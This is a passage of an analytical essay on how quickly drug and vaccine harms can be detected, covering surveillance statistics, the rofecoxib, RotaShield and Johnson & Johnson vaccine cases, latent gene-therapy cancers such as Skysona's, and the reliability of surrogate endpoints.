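Active surveillance uses records that exist whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Insurance claims show who was enrolled, which medicines pharmacies dispensed to them and what diagnoses they later received. Analysts can calculate the rate of a diagnosis among a drug's users and compare it with the rate among similar people on another drug. They check a sample of full medical records to see whether the diagnoses in the claims are right. The FDA began building such a system, Sentinel, in 2008, and by 2016 it held data on 178 million health-plan members.

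These systems work best when analysts look at the data often, but frequent looking creates false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years (1 − 0.95^12). Repeated tests on one growing set of data overlap, which lowers the figure, though it stays well above 5%. Sequential testing corrects for this. One version, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, compares the number of cases observed so far, c, with the number expected, u. When c is larger than u, it calculates

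c × ln(c/u) − (c − u)

The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under the best-fitting increase in risk than under no increase. Analysts set the alarm threshold in advance so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole surveillance period stays at, say, 5%.

Platt and other researchers ran rofecoxib through historical data on 7 million health-plan members, with naproxen users as the comparison. A signal appeared in month 34, after 28 heart attacks among new users, when the relative risk was 1.79. About 16 heart attacks were therefore expected. With these numbers the formula gives 3.9, which means the data were about 50 times likelier if the drug raised the risk than if it did not. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied the sequential test to five known drug harms in nine health plans.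 The test detected four of them, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and gave no signal for two drug-event pairs with no expected link, which were included as a check.

Platt estimated that with 100 million people under observation, the rofecoxib signal would have appeared in the second or third month. Simple proportion gives the same answer, since 34 months × 7/100 is 2.4 months. But this assumes that the number of users is constant from the start. If it grows at a constant rate from zero, total person-time grows with the square of elapsed time, and the wait falls only to about nine months.

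A signal that early may have been impossible anyway, because the harm took time to appear. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British general-practice records and found that heart attacks, strokes and heart failure clearly rose only after three months of continuous rofecoxib use. The researchers tested the data at yearly intervals. They could detect the risk after two years when they compared each patient's exposure just before the event with the same patient's earlier exposure, and after three years when they compared patients with one another.

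Patadia and colleagues found a signal much sooner, in the third quarter of 2000, using records from a network covering 30 million Europeans. That was one quarter after use of the drug rose sharply in those databases. But their method did not correct for differences between users and non-users, and the relative risk later fell from 4.5 to about 2. They also warned that records can take six months to a year to reach researchers. It therefore seems safer to expect a signal within one to two years of launch than within three months.

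### RotaShield and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

Vaccines can be quicker to assess because many people receive them within a short period and some of their harms appear within days. The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, on 31 August 1998. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference was too small to rule out chance, but the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and a federal advisory committee asked for monitoring.

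By 7 July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 cases of intussusception, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so the weeks following each dose totaled nearly 29,000 infant-years. At the usual rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about 15 cases would occur in those weeks by chance, more than the 11 reported. But CDC knew that reporting was incomplete, so it checked hospital records at the health plan Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. There, the risk in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times normal, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's figures also suggested a higher risk. In mid-July, CDC recommended suspending the vaccine, before any of the evidence was conclusive.

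The fuller investigation had begun on 27 May, after nine reported cases, according to *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001). It found 20 to 30 times the normal risk in the two weeks after the first dose, and one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At up to three doses each, 1.5 million doses would have reached at least 500,000 infants and caused at least 50 to 100 extra cases, so most cases had gone unreported. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*.

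The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine shows how quickly a rare harm can be found when uptake is fast and the harm is distinctive. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021, and the CDC and FDA recommended pausing its use 45 days later, on 13 April. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reports that, after more than 6.8 million doses, six people had developed blood clots in the brain's veins combined with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. This combination is so rare that six cases stood out among millions of doses, where six ordinary clots would not have. Doctors in Europe had also just described similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine, so American doctors knew what to look for.

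MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, counted 15 cases by 21 April, after 7.98 million doses. Symptoms had begun 6 to 15 days after vaccination. Twelve of the patients had clots in the brain's veins, twice the number known at the time of the pause, although the number of doses had risen by only about a sixth. Some of the new cases may have come from recent doses, but others were probably found because of publicity, as happened with rofecoxib. At roughly two cases per million doses, the rule of three implies that a trial would need to vaccinate about 1.6 million people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which is more than any ordinary trial includes.

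### What AI can add

AI can do most to shorten the parts of the delay that depend on people noticing problems and recording them. The Scientist's *How safe is your medicine cabinet* describes an early example from 2010, when a Boston hospital team built software that sent reports of suspected drug reactions to the FDA directly from doctors' electronic notes. Twenty-six clinicians who had submitted no reports in the previous year filed 217 in five months. The software made reporting easier for doctors who already suspected a reaction. A language model can also read the notes of doctors who suspected nothing and find symptoms that were never recorded as billing codes.

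When a model searches medical records for cases of a condition, even a small rate of false flags can hide most of a drug's effect. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has the condition, and a model reading a million records finds 95% of the true cases but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags about 10,900 records, of which only 950 are correct. Now suppose a drug doubles the risk. The model flags 1.09% of non-users and 1.19% of users, so the relative risk appears to be 1.09 instead of 2. Nearly all of this error comes from the false flags, which add about one percentage point to both groups' rates, and very little comes from the missed cases. A second, more careful reading of the flagged records would remove much of the error. Expert panels have traditionally done this by hand, but it is affordable when a model does the reading.

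Software can also help find duplicate reports. A doctor, a parent and a manufacturer can all report the same case to the US vaccine system, and counting two cases twice would matter when six are enough to stop a vaccination campaign. Software can compare dates, ages and descriptions across reports that describe the same event differently.

Judging causation from a single report is harder, because the necessary information may not exist. Thirteen of the 15 infants in the RotaShield reports had received other vaccines at the same time. No reader, however capable, could tell from one such record which vaccine, if any, was responsible. Researchers found the answer by comparing vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones.

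AI could also help find harms that nobody suspected. Platt thought that surveillance should first focus on harms that experts had reason to expect, since methods for finding unexpected ones were much less developed. The Scientist noted that Sentinel's pilot version, with data on 110 million people, had only followed up harms that were already suspected. A model that can read pharmacology papers, trial results and patient notes might suggest links that no specialist would think to test. It could also have repeated the pooled rofecoxib analysis each time a trial produced results, but only if Merck or FDA had given it the unpublished ones.

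Performance still depends on the kind of harm. *Signal detection for recently approved products* tested a method that compares each patient's risk during treatment with the same patient's risk at other times. It flagged 13 of 16 outcomes across three drugs, including one outcome within nine months of the drug's launch. The method caught all the sudden events but did less well with harms that develop slowly. In *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, Coste et al. (2022) found that fewer than 10% of the studies they reviewed reported performance separately by type of drug or outcome, so it is hard to know which method to trust for a new drug.

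### More signals, more false alarms

A system that tests everything quickly will also raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks 100 new drugs for 100 possible harms each, and 50 of these 10,000 drug-harm pairs are real harms. For the table, we assume that the system collects enough data to find 90% of the real harms.

| Chance of a false alarm per pairing | False alarms | Real harms found | Share of alarms that are real | Person-time needed |
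|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 498 | 45 | 8% | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 45 | 31% | 1.5 times as much |
| 0.1% | 10 | 45 | 82% | 2.2 times as much |

Cutting false alarms fiftyfold therefore requires a little over twice the person-time. A system that grows from 7 million people to 100 million collects 14 times as much person-time each month, so it can meet the stricter threshold and still detect signals about six times sooner if drug use is steady.

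This calculation covers only alarms that arise by chance. People who take a drug differ from people who don't, and more data will not remove that difference. In the British rofecoxib study, the two designs used the same records but gave relative risks of 1.18 and 1.83 over the full period, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. With 100 million patients, a bias of 10% would look like a highly significant harm. Better study designs can reduce such errors, and AI may help to choose them, but some signals will still need a randomised trial, even with the stricter threshold.

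Acting on a signal can also do harm, even when the signal is real. MacNeil and colleagues cite a model in which resuming Johnson & Johnson vaccination at half its earlier rate would prevent between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months, with 26 expected cases of the clotting syndrome. The balance was much closer for younger women, with six deaths prevented and seven clotting cases per million doses. Vaccination resumed with a warning after a ten-day pause, but the share of survey respondents willing to take this vaccine had fallen from 49% to 19%. Pausing a product for every early signal would do a lot of damage. A regulator would keep most of the gain in time if it used early signals to start investigations and paused products only for severe harms with few alternative explanations.

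### How much sooner?

The three cases allow a rough estimate of what population-wide records and prompt analysis could have saved.

| Product | Actual time from launch or approval | Estimated time | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | 64 months to withdrawal | 12 to 30 months | 2 to 5 |
| RotaShield | 10.5 months to suspension | 4 to 5 months | 2 to 3 |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | 45 days to pause | 31 to 39 days | 1.2 to 1.5 |

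For rofecoxib, the estimate is 9 to 24 months to detect a safety signal and another three to six to reach a decision. FDA received the VIGOR trial results 13 months after launch, and acting on them then would have achieved much the same without any new database.

The RotaShield figure of four or five months assumes that complete records of about 50,000 vaccinated infants would probably have been enough to detect the risk. Among that many infants, about one would have an obstruction within two weeks by chance, and the vaccine would cause five to ten more. Chance alone would produce four or more cases less than 2% of the time. With the vaccine's effect added, even at the lower estimate, there would be four or more about 85% of the time. If doses rose steadily from October 1998, doctors had vaccinated 50,000 infants by about mid-November. The remaining months allow for the two-week risk period,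 incomplete coverage, checking the finding and making a decision.

The estimate for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine assumes that officials would have paused its use after three to six cases, each recognised at the first symptoms. It would still have taken 1.6 to 3.2 million doses to produce that many cases, and patients would still have taken about eight days to fall ill. Hardly any of the delay was avoidable, because uptake was fast, the harm was easy to notice and officials were already watching for it.

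AI therefore shortens reporting and analysis more than the other four parts of the delay. Having more patients shortens accumulation until latency sets the limit. Clearer evidence can speed up decisions, although in the rofecoxib case the people responsible had strong evidence for years and explained it away.

The Johnson & Johnson vaccine also shows how much harm fast uptake could have caused. Americans received nearly 8 million doses in about seven weeks. Had the clotting syndrome been as common as RotaShield's bowel obstructions, at one or two cases per 10,000 people, they would have caused 800 to 1,600 cases. Doctors would have noticed the syndrome sooner, but anyone vaccinated in the week or two before the first patients fell ill would already have been at risk.

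## Which harms appear only after years, however closely people are watched?

The clotting syndrome caused by the Johnson & Johnson vaccine appeared within about two weeks, so officials could act after a few million doses. If it had taken ten years to appear, even the closest monitoring in those first weeks would not have revealed it. How long a harm takes to appear depends on processes inside the body, some of which take decades.

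### Cancers that need several mutations

A cell usually needs several separate genetic changes before it becomes cancerous. Suppose it needs k changes, and each has the same small chance u of occurring in that cell in any year. The chance that the cell has all of them after t years is roughly

(u × t)^k

If a cancer requires four changes in a cell, the number of cases by the end of the first year is (1/10)^4, or one ten-thousandth, of the number by the end of the tenth. Armitage and Doll proposed a model of this kind in *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* (1954) to explain why death rates from many cancers rise with about the sixth power of age. A drug that causes one of the changes leaves the rest to chance, so a person can carry that change for years without falling ill. The formula ignores that a mutated cell may multiply faster than its neighbours,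 which shortens the wait because later mutations can then occur in more cells.

Early gene therapy gave researchers an unusually clear view of this process, because they knew the date of the first change and could find its position. Boys with an inherited immune deficiency called SCID-X1 lack a working copy of a gene that immune cells need. Doctors in Paris took stem cells from the boys' bone marrow, inserted a working copy using a modified virus, called a vector, and returned the cells. This type of vector inserts its DNA at unpredictable places. *Insertional oncogenesis in 4 patients after retrovirus-mediated gene therapy of SCID-X1* (Hacein-Bey-Abina et al., 2008) reported that the treatment had worked in nine of ten boys, but that four of the nine had developed leukaemia 31 to 68 months later. In all four, the vector had landed near a proto-oncogene, a normal gene that can drive cancer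 when it is too active. The leukaemia cells had also acquired mutations elsewhere.

*Gene therapy for the leukodystrophies* reports six such leukaemias among patients in the early trials, and FDA halted this kind of treatment in the early 2000s. The risk was high enough that researchers didn't need more patients to detect it. But the Paris boys had no leukaemia to detect for the first two and a half years after treatment.

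### Slow damage, and harm to the next generation

Some drugs damage an organ a little each year, and patients notice nothing until it has lost its spare capacity. Hydroxychloroquine, a treatment for lupus and arthritis, can harm the retina in this way. In *The Risk of Toxic Retinopathy in Patients on Long-term Hydroxychloroquine Therapy*, Melles and Marmor (2014) found retinal damage in fewer than 2% of patients during the first ten years on an ordinary dose, but in almost 20% after twenty years. Even a ten-year trial would have understated the risk of taking the drug for twenty years by about a factor of ten.

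Other harms appear only when a person reaches a certain age. Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. Between 1966 and 1969, a Boston hospital treated several young women for adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that doctors had almost never seen in women so young. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) compared eight patients, all born between 1946 and 1951, with 32 women of similar age born in the same hospitals. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES early in pregnancy, and none of the 32 other mothers had. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a million. The FDA advised doctors against using DES in pregnancy in November 1971.

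The patients had fallen ill between the ages of about 15 and 22. Following their mothers closely would not have revealed this cancer, because it developed in the daughters, and examining the daughters as small children would probably not have revealed it either. Melnick and colleagues (1987) later estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters by the age of 34. A trial of ordinary size would probably have missed the cancer even with a lifetime of follow-up. In 1953 researchers in Chicago published a trial in which about 840 pregnant women took DES. Those women would have had about 420 daughters, and at one case per 1,000 there is about a 66% chance that none of the daughters would develop the cancer.

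The Chicago trial did find that DES failed to prevent miscarriages, but doctors kept prescribing it for another 18 years. The cancer was impossible to detect in 1953, but stopping prescriptions because the drug didn't work would have spared everyone exposed after that date. Even when a drug's harms take years to appear, that doesn't justify ignoring questions that can be answered quickly, such as whether it works.

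### What more people can reveal

A toy model makes it possible to calculate how far large numbers can offset latency. Suppose that a single exposure eventually makes one person in 1,000 ill, with a median latency of ten years. The latencies follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two-thirds of cases then appear between about 6 and 16 years after exposure. The share of eventual cases that have appeared by year t is

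Φ( ln(t/10) / 0.5 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By year three the share is 0.8%. If a million people are exposed on the same day, about 1,000 will eventually fall ill, and about eight of them will do so within three years. The expected number in the first year is 0.002, so there will almost certainly be none. If only 10,000 people are exposed, the expected number by year three is 0.08.

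The next table gives the wait until there is a 95% chance that at least one person has fallen ill. It assumes that doctors recognise the first case at once and that the illness has no other cause.

| People exposed at once | Eventual cases | Wait for a first case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 7.7 years |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3.9 years |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2.5 years |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1.8 years |
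| 100 million | 100,000 | 1.3 years |

Exposing ten thousand times as many people shortens the wait less than sixfold here. If the risk were constant from the first dose, it would shorten the wait ten-thousandfold, because only person-time would matter. The larger group helps because it includes more of the rare cases with unusually short latencies, and each further gain requires exposing ten times as many people. If the exposure is a one-off injection, withdrawing the product protects only those who haven't had it yet. In the group of a million, eight cases appear by year three and another 992 follow.

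The officials looking at those eight cases wouldn't know that, however. The share of cases that appear early depends heavily on how much the latencies vary, which nobody knows for a new product. If the median is still ten years but the standard deviation is 0.8, eight cases by year three imply only about 120 in total. If the standard deviation is 0.3, they imply about 270,000, more than a quarter of everyone exposed. The exact timing of the eight cases and experience with similar products would narrow this range. Still, monitoring a large population can reveal a slow harm well before anyone can tell how common it will be.

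### Skysona

Skysona, a gene therapy for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, is a recent example of this problem. In this inherited disease, fatty acids build up and the brain loses the insulation around its nerve fibres. Untreated boys die within ten years of diagnosis, according to *Retroviral gene therapy in Germany with a view on previous experience*. Doctors collect a boy's blood stem cells, use a vector to add a working copy of the faulty gene, destroy his remaining marrow with chemotherapy and return the altered cells.

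Skysona's vector belongs to a newer family that researchers redesigned to be less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. *Gene and Cellular Therapies for Leukodystrophies* notes that testing before the trials did not identify cancer from badly placed insertions as a quantifiable hazard. Researchers also found no evidence of such cancer among the first 17 boys after a median follow-up of 29.4 months.

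FDA (2025) gives the number of blood cancers in Skysona patients at approval and in July 2025. Fierce Pharma's *FDA considers 'regulatory action' for bluebird's Skysona after blood cancer reports* gives the number that doctors had published in between.

| Date | Trial patients with blood cancer | Time from treatment to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 (approval) | 3 of 67 (4%) | |
| October 2024 | 7 of 67 (10%) | 14 months to 7 years 8 months |
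| July 2025 | 10 of 67 (15%) | 14 months to 10 years |

All three counts cover the same 67 boys, so the rise from 4% to 15% came with time, not from treating more patients. At approval, half of the boys had been followed for two years or less. By July 2025, the longest anyone had been followed was about ten years, so later cases may still appear.

BioSpace's *Bluebird's Gene Therapy Skysona Under FDA Safety Probe for Hematologic Malignancies* reported that researchers linked the cancers to vector insertions in cancer genes and to accumulated mutations in other genes, including CDKN2A, WT1 and KRAS. This fits the idea that the cancers develop through several mutations. The vector would have made the first change within days, and the others took between one and ten years.

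FDA announced an investigation in November 2024. In August 2025 it reported that it had strengthened the boxed warning and restricted Skysona to boys who have no matched donor for an ordinary stem-cell transplant. By then nine of the ten patients had received a donor transplant to treat their cancer, and one patient had died from causes related to cancer treatment. FDA kept the product on the market because the disease itself is so dangerous. In an analysis described in Healio's *Gene therapy benefits boys with rare brain disease* (2024), 81% of treated boys had survived without major disability over a median of six years.

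For some boys, the benefit takes even longer to judge than the harm. In one form of the disease, which at first affects only the nerve tracts that control movement, symptoms don't usually begin until adulthood. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), the current Skysona label, describes two untreated patients with this form who stayed well for about ten years after diagnosis, then developed symptoms at 19 and 20. Ten boys with the same form received Skysona in the trials, and the oldest was 15 when doctors last examined him. Two of the ten have had a blood cancer, and another developed symptoms and worsening brain lesions about six months after treatment. Nobody can yet tell whether the treatment helped the other seven, because boys with this form may have no symptoms at this age even without treatment.

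### Fifteen years of follow-up

Regulators have allowed for such delays since the SCID leukaemias. In FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020), the recommended length of follow-up depends on what the product does inside the body:

- 15 years for vectors that insert themselves into a patient's DNA, as Skysona's does
- up to 15 years for genome editing, which may alter DNA at unintended places, and for viruses or bacteria that can lie dormant or cause lasting infection
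- up to five years for adeno-associated virus (AAV) vectors, which mostly stay outside the patient's chromosomes.

A company may not have to follow patients long-term if its product soon disappears from the body and leaves the genome unchanged. Where follow-up is needed, patients have a yearly physical examination for the first five years. After that, a yearly phone call or questionnaire can be enough, unless earlier results show a need for closer monitoring.

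Companies can still get approval before the 15 years are up. FDA expects many trial patients to still be in follow-up when a product goes on sale, and it approved Skysona on the condition that the company run a 15-year safety study. The fifteenth year also has no special biological significance. In the toy model, 15 years of follow-up would capture 79% of eventual cases, compared with only 8% for five years. FDA now advises lifelong monitoring for Skysona patients. FDA Law Blog's *Strengthening Postapproval Monitoring* (2025) describes a draft on monitoring after approval that also raises the possibility of lifetime monitoring for some products, while still relying on the 2020 recommendations.

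The five-year figure for AAV may be too short. In January 2026 the FDA halted trials of two AAV therapies made by Regenxbio after a routine scan found a brain tumour in a five-year-old with no symptoms. The child had received one of the therapies, RGX-111, four years earlier. According to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA puts REGENXBIO gene therapy trials on hold after brain tumour*, preliminary tests found vector DNA inserted in the tumour's genome and linked it to an overactive proto-oncogene, PLAG1. This suggests the therapy may have caused the tumour, but Regenxbio said no causal link had been established, according to BioPharma Dive. This is only one case, but it was found just a year before the recommended follow-up could have ended.

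### Can a growing clone give early warning?

Doctors needn't wait for the disease if they can detect the process that leads to it. Gene therapy offers one of the best opportunities to do this. The vector inserts itself at a different place in each stem cell's DNA, and all of that cell's descendants inherit the insertion at the same place, so its position works like a barcode. By sequencing a blood sample, a laboratory can estimate what share of the altered cells descends from each original cell. If one family of cells, called a clone, grows from 1% to 30% of the altered cells, something is helping it multiply.

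The FDA recommends testing the blood for vector DNA at least every six months for five years, then yearly for the next ten. If at least 1% of cells carry the vector, laboratories should map the insertions, and if one clone dominates, they should repeat the analysis within three months. For Skysona, doctors map insertions at least twice in the first year and then annually. The label singles out clones that reach at least 10% and have an insertion in a cancer-related gene.

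All ten Skysona patients with cancer had dominant clones at diagnosis. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how long before diagnosis the clones were visible, or how many of the other 57 boys have dominant clones and remain well. The position of an insertion is also not enough to identify who is in danger. Every boy in the trials has insertions in MECOM, the gene involved in six of the ten cancers, and FDA says it is unknown which of these insertions are likely to lead to cancer. In three of the ten patients, the dominant insertions were not in a proto-oncogene.

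A growing clone can even be good for the patient. Fraietta and colleagues (2018) described a man with leukaemia whose engineered immune cells came to be dominated by a single clone, which helped to clear his cancer. But growth that seems helpful at first can precede disease. Ott and colleagues (2006) reported on two adults with another inherited immune disorder, in whom insertions in MECOM and two other genes had expanded the corrected cells three- to fourfold. The researchers thought this had probably made the treatment work better. Stein and colleagues (2010) then reported that both patients had developed myelodysplasia, a bone-marrow disease that can turn into leukaemia. The expansion had been visible well before the disease, but nobody could reliably tell what it would lead to.

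Clone tracking has therefore helped more with the care of individual patients than with measuring a product's risk. Doctors can use it to decide whom to examine more often, and an early diagnosis leaves more time to arrange a transplant. Slow platelet recovery is an even earlier warning sign, as Skysona patients whose platelets have not recovered by day 60 seem to be at higher risk. But doctors could recognise that pattern only after some of the boys had developed cancer. For the first product of its kind, no one knows which early signs matter until the full latency has passed. Doctors can then apply what they learned to later products, provided that those products cause harm in the same way.

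The method also depends on having tissue to sample. Blood is easy to collect, but FDA accepts that direct monitoring of the brain may be unethical or impossible. Doctors then rely on scans, which can turn up findings nobody knows how to interpret. After the RGX-111 tumour, Regenxbio added spinal scans to its monitoring of children who had received its other halted therapy, RGX-121, for Hunter syndrome. The scans found small nodules or cysts in five participants three to six years after treatment, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Places RGX-121 Gene Therapy for MPS II on Clinical Hold* (2026). None had symptoms, and radiologists thought the growths were probably benign. Because doctors don't routinely scan the spines of children with this syndrome, nobody knows how many untreated patients have the same growths. Scanning untreated patients could answer that fairly soon, but it will take years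 of further scans to find out whether the growths are harmless.

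## Can an early marker or a simulation replace the wait?

Those further scans would be unnecessary if someone could predict from today's images which of the children's growths will turn dangerous. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that any delay is irreducible, because people have to wait for a result only as long as nobody can predict it. Doctors already act on such predictions when they adjust a patient's blood-pressure medicine based on the cuff reading instead of waiting to see who has a stroke. If AI could find an equally useful early sign for every slow outcome, or simulate the body well enough to do without one, the fraction f in Amdahl's law would shrink towards zero.

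### Why correlation is not enough

The cuff reading is a surrogate endpoint, as tumour shrinkage is in some cancer trials. In the 1980s cardiologists had another that seemed just as sensible, the suppression of extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. People who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether doing so saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the marker had improved in everyone. Over an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 people on encainide or flecainide died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but there were 43 such deaths among people taking them and 16 among those on placebo.

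A simple model shows how this can happen. The treatment's total effect on the outcome is

a × b + d

where a is its effect on the marker, b is the marker's effect on the outcome, and d is the treatment's effect on the outcome by every other route. A short trial measures a. Watching untreated patients gives an estimate of b, although it may be a bad one: if extra beats are merely a sign of a damaged heart, b is close to zero however strong the correlation. Neither kind of study measures d. In CAST, d was harmful and much larger than any benefit from calmer heartbeats.

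In the extreme case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a good marker but worsens the outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule this out. Better marker values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not worsen the marker, and among people with the same marker value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. To check the last condition, researchers need outcomes from treated people, which the marker was supposed to make unnecessary.

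For a marker to serve as a surrogate endpoint, therefore, the treatment's effect on the marker must predict its effect on the outcome, which is a stricter requirement than correlation. Researchers check this by plotting many randomised trials, one point for each, with the effect on the marker on one axis and the effect on the outcome on the other. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the marker effects account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The cancer figures in the table come from *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022), and the bone figures from *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025).

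| Marker | Outcome | Trials | R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour gone by the time of surgery | Survival without relapse or other events | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| Survival without relapse, HER2-positive breast cancer | Survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Time until colorectal cancer grows, older trials | Survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
| Time until colorectal cancer grows, later analysis | Survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |
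| Hip bone density at 24 months | Spinal fractures | 14 | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) |
| Hip bone density at 12 months | Spinal fractures | 17 | 0.59 (0.19–0.75) |

The first row shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Women whose breast tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery had relapses and other events at less than half the rate of women whose tumour remained. Yet drugs that cleared more tumours did not reliably delay relapse. One possible reason is that doctors treat women with remaining tumour more aggressively after surgery, which can make up for a weaker first drug.

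A surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In colorectal cancer, delayed tumour growth predicted survival almost perfectly when patients had few other drug options. The link has since weakened, and Buyse and colleagues suggest this is because patients now receive effective treatments after their tumour starts growing again.

Even a valid surrogate usually leaves a long wait. In HER2-positive breast cancer, it takes about six years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 for a fifth to die. Counting relapses as well as deaths therefore shortens the wait by a factor of about 2.2. That is a large gain for one trial, but far less than the hundredfold acceleration that AI may bring to desk work.

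### What happened to cancer drugs approved on surrogates

Under accelerated approval, FDA approves drugs based on surrogate measures and checks their benefit later. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that FDA approved this way from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, randomised trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them (30%) and no survival benefit for 30 (33%). The effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33. Of the 90 uses, 16 had left the market and 51 had gained regular approval.

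A cancer drug can get regular approval without anyone having checked the surrogate against survival. Naci and colleagues found that 26 of the 51 conversions to regular approval were again based on surrogates. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials that supported conversions from 1992 to 2021. Twenty-five showed longer survival at the time of conversion, and only seven of the other 52 did so over the next five years or so.

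The share of drug uses with a benefit is only slightly higher when quality of life is counted as well as survival. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* found that 20 of 46 drug uses with more than five years of follow-up had improved one or the other.

A trial that finds no survival benefit doesn't prove that the drug is useless. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which narrows the difference between the groups, and some trials are too small to detect a modest gain. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the drug company Genentech, found better outcomes with most of the drugs it studied than with existing treatments. But it used records of ordinary care, where the patients who get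 a new drug may differ from those who don't.

The benefits were also uneven. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life. Three approvals, for skin and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of those years. More than half of the 179,000 patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. Acting on surrogates gave patients a few excellent drugs years sooner, along with many whose value was small or unknown.

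Confirmatory trials may be becoming rarer. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes research that found FDA increasingly grants cancer drugs regular approval based on surrogate endpoints from the start, without requiring a confirmatory trial.

### Twelve years to accept bone density

Osteoporosis drugs are meant to prevent fractures. Fractures are infrequent even among people with weak bones, so late-stage trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants and several years. Bone density is much quicker to measure, and doctors have used it routinely since the 1980s.

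A trial of fluoride made bone density less trusted as a surrogate for fractures. In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues gave 202 women with osteoporosis either fluoride or a placebo for four years. They reported that fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35% but did not reduce spinal fractures, and that other fractures became more common. Fluoride changes the mineral in bone, making it denser but more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that their osteoporosis drugs prevented fractures.

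In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to get bone density accepted again as a stand-in for fractures in osteoporosis trials. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the project. Dennis Black of the University of California, San Francisco, said that the researchers collected data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomised trials from about 15 companies. The trials had already recorded both density and fractures, so the project needed no new patients. The researchers took until 2018 to find the data, negotiate with its owners and analyse it. The FDA's qualification process took another seven years. The project cost about $2 million, while one late-stage osteoporosis trial often costs more than $500 million.

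The biologist Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, blames the 12 years on scattered data, weak incentives to pay for work that benefits every company, and a slow regulatory pathway. All three problems could be reduced. If the data had been in one place and regulators had decided promptly, the same study might have taken a year or two.

The time saved is less than one might expect from the effort involved. FDA (2025) accepts the change in hip density after 24 months in place of fractures, and fracture trials take two to five years, so a company saves at most three years. The larger benefit is that trials would need fewer patients. IFP estimates that 500 to 1,000 would be enough. Measuring density after only 12 months would save another year but predict fractures less well. For fractures that cause symptoms, R² falls from 0.71 at 24 months to 0.46 at 12.

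### Who can share a wait that others have already served?

SABRE's researchers could use existing data because more than 100,000 people had already spent years in trials. At some point, a marker or simulator has to be checked against the slow outcomes it is meant to predict. Developers of the first drugs of a type therefore have to wait for those outcomes, but once the marker or simulator has passed, developers of later drugs of the same type can rely on it.

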